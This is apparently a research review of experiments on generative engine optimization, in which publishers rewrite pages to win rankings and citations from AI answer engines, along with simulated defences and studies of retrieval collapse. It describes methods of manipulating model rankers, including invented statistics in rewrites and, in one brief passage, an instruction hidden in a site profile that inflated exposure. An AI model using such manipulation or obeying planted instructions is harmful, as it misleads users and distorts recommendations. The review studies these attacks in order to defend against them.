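The newest experiment, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares an unchanged page with rewritten ones on the live web. It used a public website that listed fictional products from 80 brands. Each brand had six versions of one product, all with the same specifications. One version kept its original description and reviews, and the other five were each rewritten with a different GEO method. For each brand, Kong and colleagues gave the six addresses to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini and asked for a ranking. They also gave the text directly to several other models without web access. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first for about 17% of brands and have an average rank of 3.5.

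| Engine or model | Original version ranked first | Original version's average rank out of six | CORE version ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-6 | 2.5% | 5.28 | 76.3% |
| Grok in Expert mode | 0.0% | 5.84 | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 10.0% | 4.88 | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, text only | 2.5% | 5.36 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, text only | 44.9% | 1.85 | 2.6% |

CORE, the most successful method, adds text to a product description, has a language model rank the product against its competitors, and revises the text until the product rises in the ranking. In a last round of tuning, Kong and colleagues used ChatGPT's own rankings as feedback, which partly explains CORE's lead on ChatGPT. They did not use rankings from Grok or Gemini this way, and CORE led on both.

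On all three web engines, the untouched version usually came last or close to it. Even when Kong and colleagues replaced all the names with neutral ones, so that the word "Original" couldn't count against it, ChatGPT still never ranked it first. The untouched version did better when ChatGPT started from the brand's page and had to open the products itself, coming first for 12.5% to 13.8% of brands. Claude reversed the order and put the untouched version first more often than any other. A publisher therefore can't assume that a rewrite tuned for one model will help with another.

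Some of the results depended on the order of the addresses. With equal prices, Gemini ranked the CORE version first for 82.5% of brands when the addresses were shuffled, but for only 23.8% and 28.8% in two fixed orders. The engines received either the six addresses or a page linking to them, so they never had to find the products among competing websites.

The effects are much larger than those in *C-SEO Bench*, probably because the six versions describe the same product. A model has little besides wording to base its choice on when products are identical, whereas it can also weigh their merits when they differ. Hu's model also assumes interchangeable products, and competition to rewrite pages should be strongest in markets where products are nearly interchangeable, such as phone chargers or printer paper. That competition also helps shoppers least in these markets, because they get the same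 thing whichever page wins.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) finds an even harsher penalty for not optimizing when a model recommends only one brand. In 1,414 trials in which at least one fictional brand had not optimized its description, an unoptimized brand never received the recommendation. The benefit of optimizing was 0.802 on the paper's scale for the first brand to do so. It roughly halved with each further brand that joined, and was 0.007 when every brand optimized.

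The paper calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but a payoff of 0.007 is still slightly positive, so on these figures universal adoption leaves a brand worse off only after counting the cost of the work. Universal adoption also returned the established brand almost to its earlier share, with 99.4% of recommendations from Claude, 96.2% from GPT and 84.9% from Gemini. The newcomers gained almost nothing for their effort with two of the three models.

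### Rewriting a page out of the running

All of these experiments guarantee that the rewritten page reaches the model. In the test engine that Kim and colleagues built, a page may no longer reach the model after a change. They chose a page that had reached the model for a given query, rewrote it without reference to that query, put it back in the index, and ran the search again.

AutoGEO did worst. The proportion of its pages among the top 20 retrieved results fell from 58% to 37%, the proportion that reached the model fell from 100% to 58%, and the proportion cited in the answer fell from 50% to 39%. AutoGEO tends to make pages much longer, so the words that match a query make up less of the text. Methods that replaced common words with technical or unusual ones also did badly. One such rewrite changed "eating" to "alimentary routines", a phrase few people search for.

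*Beyond the Vacuum* found that the same method raised a page's share from 20.0% to 27.2% when the page was sure to be read. If the rewritten page has only a 58% chance of being read, its expected share falls to about 15.8%, and the publisher would have done better to leave the page alone. This estimate is only a rough guide because it combines results from two different engines, but it shows how a method can work very well in a fixed pool and still reduce the visibility of the publisher who uses it.

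Kim and colleagues' figures probably overstate the damage. They tested only pages already in the top ten, so the share in the top ten could fall but not rise, and they left out lower-ranked pages that might have gained from a rewrite. The top pages were so closely matched that small edits could reorder them, and 5.8% of the chosen pages fell only from tenth place to eleventh, which was enough to keep them from being read. The retrieval losses also depended heavily on matching by exact words. When the researchers switched to a retriever that compares meanings, AutoGEO's loss in the top 20 shrank from 36% to 2%, and the average loss across ten methods from 9% to 2%.

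Tailoring the changes to each stage, including the titles and headings that drive retrieval, raised the proportion of pages cited from 50% to 58%. But in shopping, all ten standard methods made a citation less likely, perhaps because sellers had already organized their pages for customers.

Kim and colleagues rewrote one page at a time, so nobody has yet tested different adoption rates in an engine that also has to find the pages. If every competitor lengthened its page in the same way, the handicap in retrieval might largely cancel out, as the gains do, or the engine might retrieve unoptimized pages instead. These two outcomes would give publishers opposite incentives.

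### What ranks and shares can't detect

A fixed total stays the same whether five projector pages all add real noise measurements or all add invented ones. Gains that shrink towards zero therefore support only the claim about wasted effort. They are no evidence that answers get worse as adoption rises, or that rewriting is harmless.

Some of the experiments checked the rewritten pages, though not the answers. *Beyond the Vacuum* had a language model score each page from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the original. Untouched pages scored 8.29, AutoGEO's pages 6.58, and pages from the competitor-aware method, which won the largest share, 4.90. The paper defends the lower scores as a trade-off, since the measure penalizes any added material, including true facts. That criticism of the measure is fair, but the model that rewrote the pages had no stated means of looking up facts, so it is doubtful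 how many of the additions were true.

Kong and colleagues checked the numbers in product descriptions against the product specifications and found unsupported figures, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention", in all 80 descriptions written by the method that adds statistics. The method's instructions allowed hypothetical data. ChatGPT nevertheless ranked these versions first for 10% of brands, four times as often as the accurate original. The other four methods produced only six such descriptions out of 320, so a method can win without inventing numbers, as CORE mostly did.

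Bagga and colleagues are more optimistic. Volunteers rated a sample of the team's optimized rewrites 91 out of 100 on average for faithfulness to the original listing. When the researchers also instructed the ranking models to penalize manipulative descriptions, exaggerated ones fell in the rankings, and rewording descriptions to avoid the penalty made them more sober and factual. They conclude that gains in rank under these conditions reflect better content.

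However, a better listing doesn't necessarily make for a better recommendation. The rewritten listing describes the same toaster, which was chosen at random, so moving it up helps the shopper only if the model had ranked it too low because of a poor description. Bagga and colleagues acknowledge that a higher rank doesn't establish greater satisfaction. They had only one seller rewriting at a time, so they also leave open whether widespread use would lead to an arms race and whether listings would become more or less informative.

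*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* scores the usefulness of answers as well as visibility. The adoption experiments don't score usefulness, so they can't show whether answers get better or worse as more publishers rewrite their pages. That would require measuring answer quality at each adoption rate, and so far such measurements come mainly from simulations.

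## Simulations in which publishers and engines keep adapting

In the rewriting experiments, the engine kept the same rules no matter how many publishers rewrote their pages. A real engine can respond by demoting pages that look manipulated, and publishers can then change their methods again. Simulations repeat this exchange for several rounds and score the results along the way. Language models act as both the publishers and the engine, and do most of the scoring.

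### A game in which the engine commits first

*Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models the contest as a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. The engine leads by committing to a rule for how heavily to penalize signs of manipulation, and publishers follow by rewriting their pages to their best advantage under that rule. The engine can then study the new pages and revise its rule, so the game repeats. Only the engine's rule restrains publishers in this model, whereas in Hu's they restrained one another by threatening to retaliate.

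Neither side sees the other's rule. Publishers compare pages the engine cited often with pages it cited less, and a language model turns the differences into advice for rewriting. The engine compares the old and new versions of each page and looks for changes that seem designed to win citations.

In the mathematical version, page i has a quality qᵢ and a level of manipulation mᵢ, and the engine cites it more the higher its score:

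vᵢ = βqᵢ − αmᵢ + bᵢ,

where β is the weight on quality, α is the penalty and bᵢ covers everything else. A higher α takes citations away from manipulated pages. If good pages show the same signs of manipulation, it takes citations away from them too. Weighing these effects gives a best penalty of approximately

α* = (B − kρ) / C,

or zero if this is negative. B measures how quickly the promoted pages lose visibility as the penalty rises from zero, and ρ is the correlation between quality and manipulation across pages. k grows with the engine's concern about demoting good pages by mistake, and C reflects the cost of a heavy penalty.

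Suppose B is 0.3, k is 0.5 and C is 1. The best penalty is 0.3 when manipulation is unrelated to quality (ρ = 0) and 0.1 when ρ is 0.4. Once ρ reaches 0.6, the best penalty is zero, so the engine does best by ignoring manipulation. ρ could rise because good publishers start using GEO too, or because manipulators learn to imitate good pages. For example, if every careful reviewer puts the verdict in the first paragraph, that placement no longer identifies a manipulator. The approximation is valid only for small penalties, so it indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

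In the model, the visibility a penalty removes also depends on how closely the engine's definition of manipulation matches what publishers are doing. An engine with the right α may therefore have very little effect on a new method.

### Five rounds of rewriting

In their simulation, Xu, Guo and Xiong gave the engine five candidate pages per question. They used up to 1,000 test questions from each of three sets: shopping requests, questions from the original GEO experiment, and complex research questions. Publishers rewrote their pages with AutoGEO, the tool from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*. In the main runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the answers.

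The engine tried three standard defences. A warning system labels suspicious pages, moves them down the list and tells the model to prefer other sources. A stricter rule removes any page whose suspicion score is above a threshold. A phrase filter deletes 24 expressions such as "expert-curated".

One shopping page described the video games ARK and Roblox. Under the warning, its fifth version advertised "over 100 unique dinosaurs" and elaborate multiplayer base-building systems. That version contained four to six claims that the original page didn't support. The model that rewrote the page had no stated source for them, though they could still be true, since ARK may well have that many dinosaurs. Xu, Guo and Xiong present this as a single case, so it doesn't show how quickly such claims built up elsewhere.

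The patterns the engine found in the rewrites also changed. In the first round, they were mostly about formatting, such as bullets and bold type. By the third, they included posing as an authentic source, putting claims first and avoiding an optimized look.

The answers did not score worse over the same period. Without the remedy described below, the average score a model gave them for clarity, depth and insight was 0.501 in the first round and 0.506 in the fifth. The scores begin after the first rewrite, so they would miss any drop it caused. The three criteria also leave out factual accuracy, so an answer that repeated an invented figure could still score well.

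### Crediting facts that the engine can check

A penalty gives publishers a reason to hide manipulation but no reason to write anything better. Xu, Guo and Xiong therefore add a verifiable-content reward, which credits a page for facts that the engine can check against the page's own earlier version. It works in five steps:

1. When a page changes, a language model compares the two versions and judges how large the change is.
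2. The engine uses the larger changes to draw up a list of suspicious patterns. It leaves out general advice such as "be factually correct", which would describe honest pages too.
3. It gives each page a suspicion score based on those patterns.
4. A language model counts the facts that the old version supports and the new version makes easier to find, such as a price moved up from the bottom of the page.
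5. The engine lowers the page's suspicion score for each of these facts, up to a limit, and puts the least suspicious pages first.

The formula for the last step is

new suspicion = old suspicion − λ × min(cap, credit per fact × number of facts),

where λ sets the strength of the reward. Suppose a projector page has a suspicion score of 0.5, λ is 1, each fact earns 0.1 and the cap is 0.3. A shop that moves the picture width and noise level from a table at the bottom of the page into the first paragraph lowers its score to 0.3. A shop that adds the imaginary sleep researchers earns nothing. Ten genuine facts would lower the score only to 0.2, which limits what a publisher can gain by splitting one fact into many.

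The table shows results for shopping questions after five rounds. The first column of numbers is the percentage of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence removed. The second compares the publishers' visibility under the defence with their visibility before any rewriting. The net score is the sum of the two.

| Defence | Visibility removed | Publishers' change from before rewriting | Net score | Quality of rewritten pages | Quality of answers |
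|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.724 | 0.506 |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 | 0.741 | 0.515 |
| Phrase filter | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.726 | 0.515 |
| Verifiable-content reward | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 0.760 | 0.520 |

The reward also had the highest net score with all three question sets and all three answer engines, ranging from 3.3 to 25.6. But the net score is a poor measure of success. Its definition works out to

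net = (visibility with the defence ÷ visibility without it) × (rise that the rewrites would bring without a defence).

For the reward, this is 0.856 × 19.4%, or 16.6%. For the warning, it is 0.973 × 0.7%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the second factor. Publishers that could earn the reward wrote pages that an undefended engine would have cited about 19% more than the originals, compared with about 0.7% more for publishers that faced only the warning. With the reward group's rewrites and no defence, the engine would have had a net score of 19.4, higher than the remedy's.

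The separate columns show that, with the reward, the engine reversed most of the 19% rise and still left publishers slightly better off than before. Removing suspicious pages halved publishers' visibility.

Quality scores were also highest under the reward, though by a much smaller margin than the net scores. The rewritten pages averaged 0.760, compared with 0.724 to 0.741 under the other defences. The answers averaged 0.520, compared with 0.506 to 0.515, a difference readers might not notice.

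The language model GPT-4o mini both scored the answers and counted the facts that earned credit, so publishers may partly have learned to write text that it rates highly. When models from two other companies recounted the facts, they also found more in pages written for the reward than in pages written under the warning. This supports the fact counts but not the answer scores.

In longer search sessions, where the engine searched several times before answering, the answers scored 0.600 with the reward, 0.584 with no defence and 0.578 with the warning, so the warning did slightly worse than no defence.

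The reward's biggest weakness is that it checks a page only against its own earlier version. If a shop's old page contains a false noise reading, the shop can earn credit by moving it to the top. If another shop buys a sound meter and publishes a new, accurate reading, the checker will count it as unsupported. The remedy thus rewards publishers for presenting existing facts better, but not for the original testing that, judging by Wu and colleagues' model, may be at risk. A new page has no earlier version, so it can be penalized but can't earn credit.

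Publishers can also manipulate the websites used to check their claims. Xu, Guo and Xiong tested this by letting the attacker create a second page that supported its invented claims. When the checker relied on that page, it missed a substantial share of those claims. They leave checking against trusted outside sources to future work.

### A hundred websites competing for requests

*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which a user's AI agent picks websites before seeing any of their pages. Each website has its own agent, which describes the site in a profile of up to 75 words and searches the site's documents on request. Publishers therefore compete first to be asked and then to be cited. Xu, Guo and Xiong also worked on this study, so it is not an independent check on their first one.

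The market had 100 websites with 18.4 million documents in total. Guo and colleagues replayed 4,675 real search requests in their original order, covering 60 active days. For each request, the user's agent chose five sites, the sites' agents returned documents, and a separate step selected which documents to cite. All the agents and the citation step used DeepSeek V4-Flash.

Ten of the 100 sites could revise their profiles at the end of each day, while the rest kept theirs unchanged. An adaptive site saw only the requests it had received, the documents it had returned and whether the answer had cited them. It used this history to choose up to eight topics to advertise. Guo and colleagues call an advertised topic unbacked if no answer had ever used the site's documents for it.

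The ten sites' exposure in answers rose by 48.6% compared with a run in which no site changed its profile. The quality of the agent's choice of websites fell from 51.91 to 50.66 on a 0-to-100 scale, a loss of 1.25 points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.83). The scale compares the relevance of the chosen sites with that of the best possible choice and gives more weight to the sites at the top of the list.

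The ten sites gained this exposure at the expense of the others. Users may also lose, depending on which documents change places, but an adaptive site responds only to its own gain. For example, if a fifth of an answer's weight moves from a document with a relevance grade of 3 to one with a grade of 1, the second document's site gains that fifth and the answer's average relevance falls by 0.4.

Rewriting hurt users on some topics and helped them on others. The agent's choices worsened by 4.7 points for questions about language, but improved by 0.6 points for technology and 1.9 for essays and blogs. The adaptive sites had a fair amount of material about technology, so sending them more of those requests could be useful. When none of the ten had anything relevant to a request, choices worsened by 2.7 points.

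In 30-day runs, adding keywords or polishing the language of the profiles left the ten sites' exposure almost unchanged, while claims of authority or universal coverage reduced it. Only sites that kept learning from their own results gained much. In a shorter test, hiding an instruction in a profile produced 2.38 times as much exposure as the learning method and lowered selection quality for users by another 6 points. A check at registration then excluded those profiles.

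### How much the loss varied, and when it settled

An adaptive site changed its advertised topics on 38.9% of days in the first third of the run, but on only 2.5% of the last 20 days. Guo and colleagues call this an approximate rewriting equilibrium. It is weaker than an equilibrium in the earlier games, because it shows only that one method of updating had almost stopped producing changes. A site might still have gained by switching to another method.

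The loss depended on the set-up. In two further 60-day runs, the agent's selection quality was 0.4 and 1.2 points lower than with fixed profiles. When sites could advertise more than eight topics, the loss was 2.2 points. With a small Qwen model in place of DeepSeek, rewriting still increased the adaptive sites' exposure but did not lower selection quality.

Guo and colleagues also raised the adoption rate. In the 30-day runs, selection quality fell by 1.6 points with one group of ten adaptive sites, by 2.0 with another, and by 2.5 with 30 adaptive sites. Tripling the adoption rate therefore increased the loss by roughly a quarter to a half. The groups contained different sites, so part of the difference may come from which sites adapted.

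### Learning from what websites delivered

The user's agent can't check a profile before choosing a site, but the platform can record what happened the last time the agent chose that site. Guo and colleagues use these records in a remedy called Delivery-Evidence Credit, which has two parts.

Credit operates before the agent chooses. The platform looks for earlier requests with the same need, or a similar enough need that the same material could help. If an answer to one of those requests used a document from a site, and the document's title fits the new request, the platform adds a line to that site's profile naming the old request and the document. The line contains no score or recommendation.

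Withhold operates after the agent has chosen sites. The platform drops a site from the current request if the site has changed its original profile, the agent has chosen it at least twice for comparable requests, and no answer to those requests has cited it. One site from further down the agent's list can take a vacant place if an earlier answer has cited it.

For the request "fjord formation process", for example, the agent picked WordHippo, a site about words. WordHippo had returned documents for four comparable requests, but none had appeared in an answer. The platform replaced it with ScienceDirect, whose article on fjords appeared in the new answer.

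| 60-day run | Quality of site selection | Quality of cited documents | Adaptive sites' exposure per 100 requests | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No site changes its profile | 51.91 | 41.32 | 5.11 | 0 |
| Ten sites adapt | 50.66 | 40.85 | 7.60 | 0 |
| Ten adapt, Withhold only | 50.87 | 41.12 | 7.14 | −0.02 |
| Ten adapt, Credit only | 52.06 | 41.20 | 6.36 | 0.78 |
| Ten adapt, both parts | 52.80 | 41.56 | 7.34 | 2.01 |

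The combined gain of 2.01 points is the 2.14-point improvement in the agent's choices over unchecked rewriting, minus 0.13 points for the adaptive sites' slightly lower exposure. The exchange rate between exposure and quality comes from the simulation. Unchecked rewriting lowered quality by 1.25 points and raised the adaptive sites' exposure by 2.49 units, so each unit counts as about half a point. The first two rows score zero by construction. Compared with a market in which no site changed its profile, the remedy improved the agent's choices by 0.89 points, while the adaptive sites kept 89.7% of the exposure they had gained.

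The remedy also changed what the websites wrote. By the end, the proportion of unbacked topics in their profiles was 43.8% lower than under unchecked rewriting. A site learns from its own records, and Credit brings it more requests on topics where answers have already used its documents. Withhold stops it from getting more requests on topics where it keeps failing. Since the profile has limited space, successful topics tend to displace the others.

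To separate this effect from the direct one, Guo and colleagues showed the same agent the profiles from both runs, without any evidence lines or removals. The agent's choices were 2.47 points better with the profiles written under the remedy. This is good evidence that the incentive improved the text, because only the profiles differed between the two conditions.

The written answers barely improved. GPT-4o mini's average score for correctness rose from 4.554 with unchecked rewriting to 4.571 with the remedy, and the scores for completeness and support from the cited sources rose by similar amounts. The comparison didn't include answers from the market with fixed profiles, so it can't show whether rewriting had made answers worse to begin with. The relevance grades behind the selection scores also came from a language model. In a sample of 96 documents, a human judge gave the same grade as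 the model on a four-level scale in 58% of cases, although the two agreed much more closely on whether a document answered the request at all.

The main runs kept every website's documents fixed, so sites could exaggerate in their profiles but not in the pages behind them. In a 30-day test where sites could rewrite both, the remedy raised selection quality from 50.94 to 51.97, still below the 52.61 of a market with no rewriting. The platform treats a citation as proof that a site delivered something useful. If a site gets an invented statistic cited, its record improves, so the remedy is only as reliable as the model that chooses the citations.

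The remedy might also make it harder for new websites to compete. The simulation included no newcomers, since all 100 sites were present from the first day. Among those sites, the remedy didn't concentrate requests on the ten most popular any more than unchecked rewriting did. But in an open market, a new site would start with no evidence lines and compete against sites that had accumulated them for years.

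### Whether quality kept falling

Both simulations showed degradation, but neither showed collapse or a continuing decline in the quality of answers. In the study by Xu, Guo and Xiong, at least one page gathered more unsupported claims over five rounds, but the answer scores stayed level. In a longer run, the visibility of the rewritten pages leveled off by the fifth round and stayed flat through the eighth and final round. In the market of 100 websites, the agent chose worse sites than before, but the profiles that caused the loss eventually stopped changing.

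The simulations left out most of what could produce a collapse. Users kept asking the same questions however poor the results were, and no publisher went out of business or cut its spending on original work. If such a simulation stabilizes, that is only weak evidence that a real market would stabilize over several years.

A third simulation, by a separate team, kept the engine's ranking model fixed. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, used 20 questions in each of six subject areas, with five to ten pages per question. In each of 20 rounds, they identified the five features that best distinguished the top-ranked pages from the rest. A model told to preserve the facts then rewrote about 29% of the other pages to match those features.

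Those features gradually became a weaker sign of quality. The correlation between a page's closeness to the winning features and its judged quality fell in all six areas, by an average of 0.068. For general web questions, it fell from 0.202 to 0.095. When the researchers aimed the rewrites at randomly chosen features instead, the correlation fell much less or didn't fall at all, so repeated rewriting alone doesn't explain the result. A natural explanation is that poorer pages had copied the features of better ones.

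If these features stand for manipulation in the formula for α*, then the correlation ρ fell as publishers adapted, which would justify a heavier penalty. Xu, Guo and Xiong worry about the opposite case, in which ρ rises. Whether ρ rises or falls probably depends on which publishers optimize. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, the top-ranked pages never changed and the other pages copied them, which would tend to lower ρ. If the best publishers also optimize their pages, ρ could rise.

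The pages themselves hardly got worse, with average quality nearly unchanged in several subject areas and higher for retail products. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented material in 3.4% of them, and the share with problems did not grow over time. The instructions may explain the contrast with the ARK page, since Gao and colleagues told their rewriter not to invent anything.

After 20 rounds, answers to general web questions covered about 15 percentage points less of a checklist of relevant points. This is the clearest sign in any of the three simulations that answers got worse, but it comes from only 20 questions. Coverage fell by about 3 points for news answers, rose by about 3 for debate answers, and barely changed for product recommendations.

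### What rewards add to penalties

In the market of 100 websites, Withhold alone improved the choice of sites by 0.21 points and Credit alone by 1.40. Together they improved it by 2.14, more than the sum of their separate effects. Withhold can remove a site that keeps failing, but without Credit the agent has no good evidence for choosing a better one. The adaptive sites got less exposure under Credit alone than under the two parts together.

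Xu, Guo and Xiong found a similar dependence in the five-round game. Without the reward, the net score stayed near zero, and without the penalty it became negative. The score also stayed near zero when the engine identified the verified facts to its language model but did not use them to reorder the pages. These results are weaker evidence than those from the 100 websites because they rely on the net score and share its weakness.

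Guo and colleagues also tried the verifiable-content reward in their own market. In the 30-day runs, it recovered only 0.2 of the 1.6 points that users had lost to rewriting, and it left the adaptive sites with less exposure than before they started rewriting. The test was unfavorable to the reward, which was designed for whole pages. A short profile contains few checkable facts, and an earlier version of the profile can't show whether a site has useful documents on a topic such as fjords.

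Records of past results are not enough on their own either. When the platform gave each site a single reputation score for its whole history, selection quality fell from 51.01 to 41.95. A score based only on related requests did better, at 49.17, but was still worse than no score. An average hides the fact that a site can be excellent on one subject and useless on another. Showing the agent the raw records of related requests raised quality to 52.23, compared with 53.27 for the full remedy.

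*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, found similar benefits from keeping records in a simulated shopping market. Shopping platforms proposed products to a user's agent, with a short explanation of each. Equal numbers of platforms used each of three presentation styles. The style that used confident, selectively positive language without inventing product features won between 73% and 78% of first places. When the agent kept notes on whether each platform's earlier claims had matched the simulated buyer's experience, that style's share fell to between 36% and 41%, close to an equal third, and buyers were more likely to end up with a suitable product. The records therefore helped the agent discount exaggeration, but the platforms could not change their styles, so the study did not test whether records would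 lead them to exaggerate less.

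## Experiments on search pools filled with machine-written pages

So far, publishers have mostly changed pages that already existed. A publisher with a language model can also add hundreds of new pages on a single topic at very little cost. Several experiments have measured how this affects search results and answers by starting with a fixed pool of pages and adding machine-written ones round by round.

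### Optimized pages take over the results

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries with reference answers, and saved ten Google results for each. They then added one machine-written page per question in each of 20 rounds, until these pages made up two-thirds of the pool. A ranker picked the ten best pages, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them. The ranker was either BM25, a long-established formula that scores pages by the words they share with the query, or GPT-5-nano itself.

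The well-made pages imitated the output of a content farm. GPT-5-nano merged a random combination of the original pages and their most distinctive keywords into a new article.

| Machine-written share of the pool | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
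| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

When machine-written pages made up 33% of the pool, there were only five of them for ten places, so both rankers chose nearly all of them. When they made up 67%, random selection would have filled two-thirds of the places with them, so 80% is a weaker preference than it seems.

Accuracy hardly changed, which is less surprising given that each machine-written page merged several original pages. A language model judged 66.8% of the merged pages correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals, probably because an article that combines several pages is more likely to contain the answer than any one of them. The content farm summarized good pages competently, and those pages remained in the search pool. GPT-5-nano could presumably also answer some of the questions from its training. The results include no run in which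 it answered without pages, so it is hard to tell how much the pages affected accuracy.

### Deliberately false pages

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues had a model write engaging articles without seeing the originals and then replace facts in them with plausible but wrong ones. The judge still rated 38.4% of these pages correct on the point in question.

These pages did much worse. With BM25 as the ranker, they took 14.0% of the top ten when they made up a third of the pool, 24.3% at half and 19.0% at two-thirds. With GPT-5-nano, they never took more than 0.1%. The model that wrote the answers rarely cited them, even when BM25 included them in its results. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the false pages. But accuracy with GPT-5-nano varied between 66.6% and 69.0% even though its results contained almost no false pages, so the 2.6-point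 fall could be mostly noise.

At every level, BM25 gave the false pages less than half as many places as the optimized ones. BM25 only matches words and can't judge truth, so this gap doesn't show that search engines filter out falsehoods. The optimized pages probably got more places because they contained the originals' keywords. A false page that kept those keywords and changed one important figure would probably reach the top ten far more often, but the experiment didn't include such pages.

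### Why retrievers may favour machine-written text

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had language models reword scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages, then mixed the copies with the originals. Human checkers found the two versions equally relevant in almost every case, but neural retrievers, which compare meanings instead of matching words, tended to rank the copies higher. One of them, ANCE, put a relevant copy first for 24.7% of the scientific queries and a relevant original first for 15.3%. BM25, which matches words, put a relevant copy first for 21.0% of the same queries and a relevant original first for 26.7%.

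Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, attributed this source bias to low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the text. Retests in 2026 attributed more of the bias to how developers train retrievers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result and then tested retrievers at an earlier stage of training. At that stage, the retriever Contriever ranked the human originals first for 27.7% of the scientific queries and the copies first for 22.7%. After further training on MS MARCO, it ranked the copies first for 31.0% and the originals first for 24.0%.

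*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on examples of relevant passages favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues point out that the passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable than the rest, as machine-written text is, so a retriever can learn to favour that style along with relevance. Predictability alone explains little, since its correlation with retrieval scores was only about −0.02 to −0.03.

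*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword search has no fixed preference between human-written and machine-written documents, but tends to favour machine-written ones when a language model has rephrased the query. Answer engines write their own queries, so even their keyword searches may favour machine-written pages.

If a retriever ranks one of two equivalent passages higher, that changes who gets cited but not what the user learns. The bias matters more if the resulting answers go back into the pool as new pages.

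### What repeated rounds do

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated this loop with factual questions. Five language models wrote answers from retrieved text, the answers joined the pool, and the process repeated for ten rounds. By the end, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. Much of that was due to volume, because adding five texts per question in every round would nearly fill a list of 50. But the three neural retrievers also ranked the first five machine-written texts highly, giving them between 65% and 86% of the top five places.

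Between the first round and the last, the proportion of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by an average of 21.4% on one question set and 19.4% on another, while the models' accuracy stayed level. The results filled up with texts that repeated the model's answer. When that answer was wrong, these texts pushed the correct pages down, but the model had been getting those questions wrong anyway, so its score didn't change. In the early rounds, a user who opened the sources for those questions could often have found the right answer. By the tenth round, that was almost never possible, and few of the model's answers switched between right and wrong from one round to the next.

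Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, used questions without a single right answer, such as who the best Twitch streamers are. They started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round, they had a model answer each question ten times, then expanded one or more of the answers into articles that were available as sources in the next round. They count a question as collapsed when all ten answers name the same people or products, or when the sampled answers all paraphrase one another. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. In the largest run, new articles had to compete with the original pages for retrieval, and the share of collapsed questions rose from 7.0% to 73.9%. Without added articles, they found only the ordinary variation between answers.

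When Druck and Smith replaced just one original source with the model's own article, the share of collapsed questions rose from 3.0% to 22.8%. Replacing every source raised it to 28.7%. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other machine-written pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. Its own articles also scored higher for quality, but after adjusting for that, the model was still about 26 percentage points more likely to cite an article it had written. Druck and Smith can't tell whether the model prefers its own style or agrees with its own conclusions.

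They picked the answers to publish at random, and repeated runs on the same question ended with different streamers. A publisher could instead keep asking until an answer recommended its projector, then publish that answer as an article. If the engine favoured the article as these models did, an occasional mention could become a permanent one. Nobody has tested this yet.

Uniform answers aren't necessarily worse for users. The original variation came partly from random sampling, and a person who asks once sees only one version. A more troubling result is that names survive by chance. Even names that appeared in all ten initial answers dropped out about 7–10% of the time. Druck and Smith work at Graphite, which advises companies on their visibility in AI search, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026). The firm has a commercial interest in the subject, though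 the researchers have published their raw data.

### How this differs from model collapse

"Retrieval collapse" and "RAG collapse" are named after model collapse, in which a model deteriorates because its developers train it on text from earlier models. Druck and Smith compare it to rolling a die ten times without getting a 2, then reweighting the die to match those rolls, so that it can never show a 2. Repeated training can make a model lose rare words and ideas in the same way.

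Filling a search pool with machine-written pages doesn't change the model, so removing them should restore the old answers, whereas a model trained on poor data stays affected until somebody retrains it. But retrieval can also go wrong much faster, because an answer may depend on ten pages, and a few new ones can change it as soon as the engine indexes them.

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) concludes that models trained on a mixture of real and machine-written data can keep improving if enough good original content keeps arriving. The same remedy may not work for an answer engine, because plenty of original pages can exist and still rank below their copies.

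None of the retrieval experiments produced collapse in the stronger sense, where answers keep getting worse. Yu and colleagues found that machine-written pages took over the results, and Druck and Smith found that answers became uniform.

### Ten pages with one origin

Suppose an answer gives a projector's noise level as 28 decibels and cites ten pages. One page is a review by someone who measured the noise, and the other nine are rewrites of that review. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the answer is right 90% of the time whether the engine cites one page or ten. An accuracy test covering many projectors would show no change as the copies spread.

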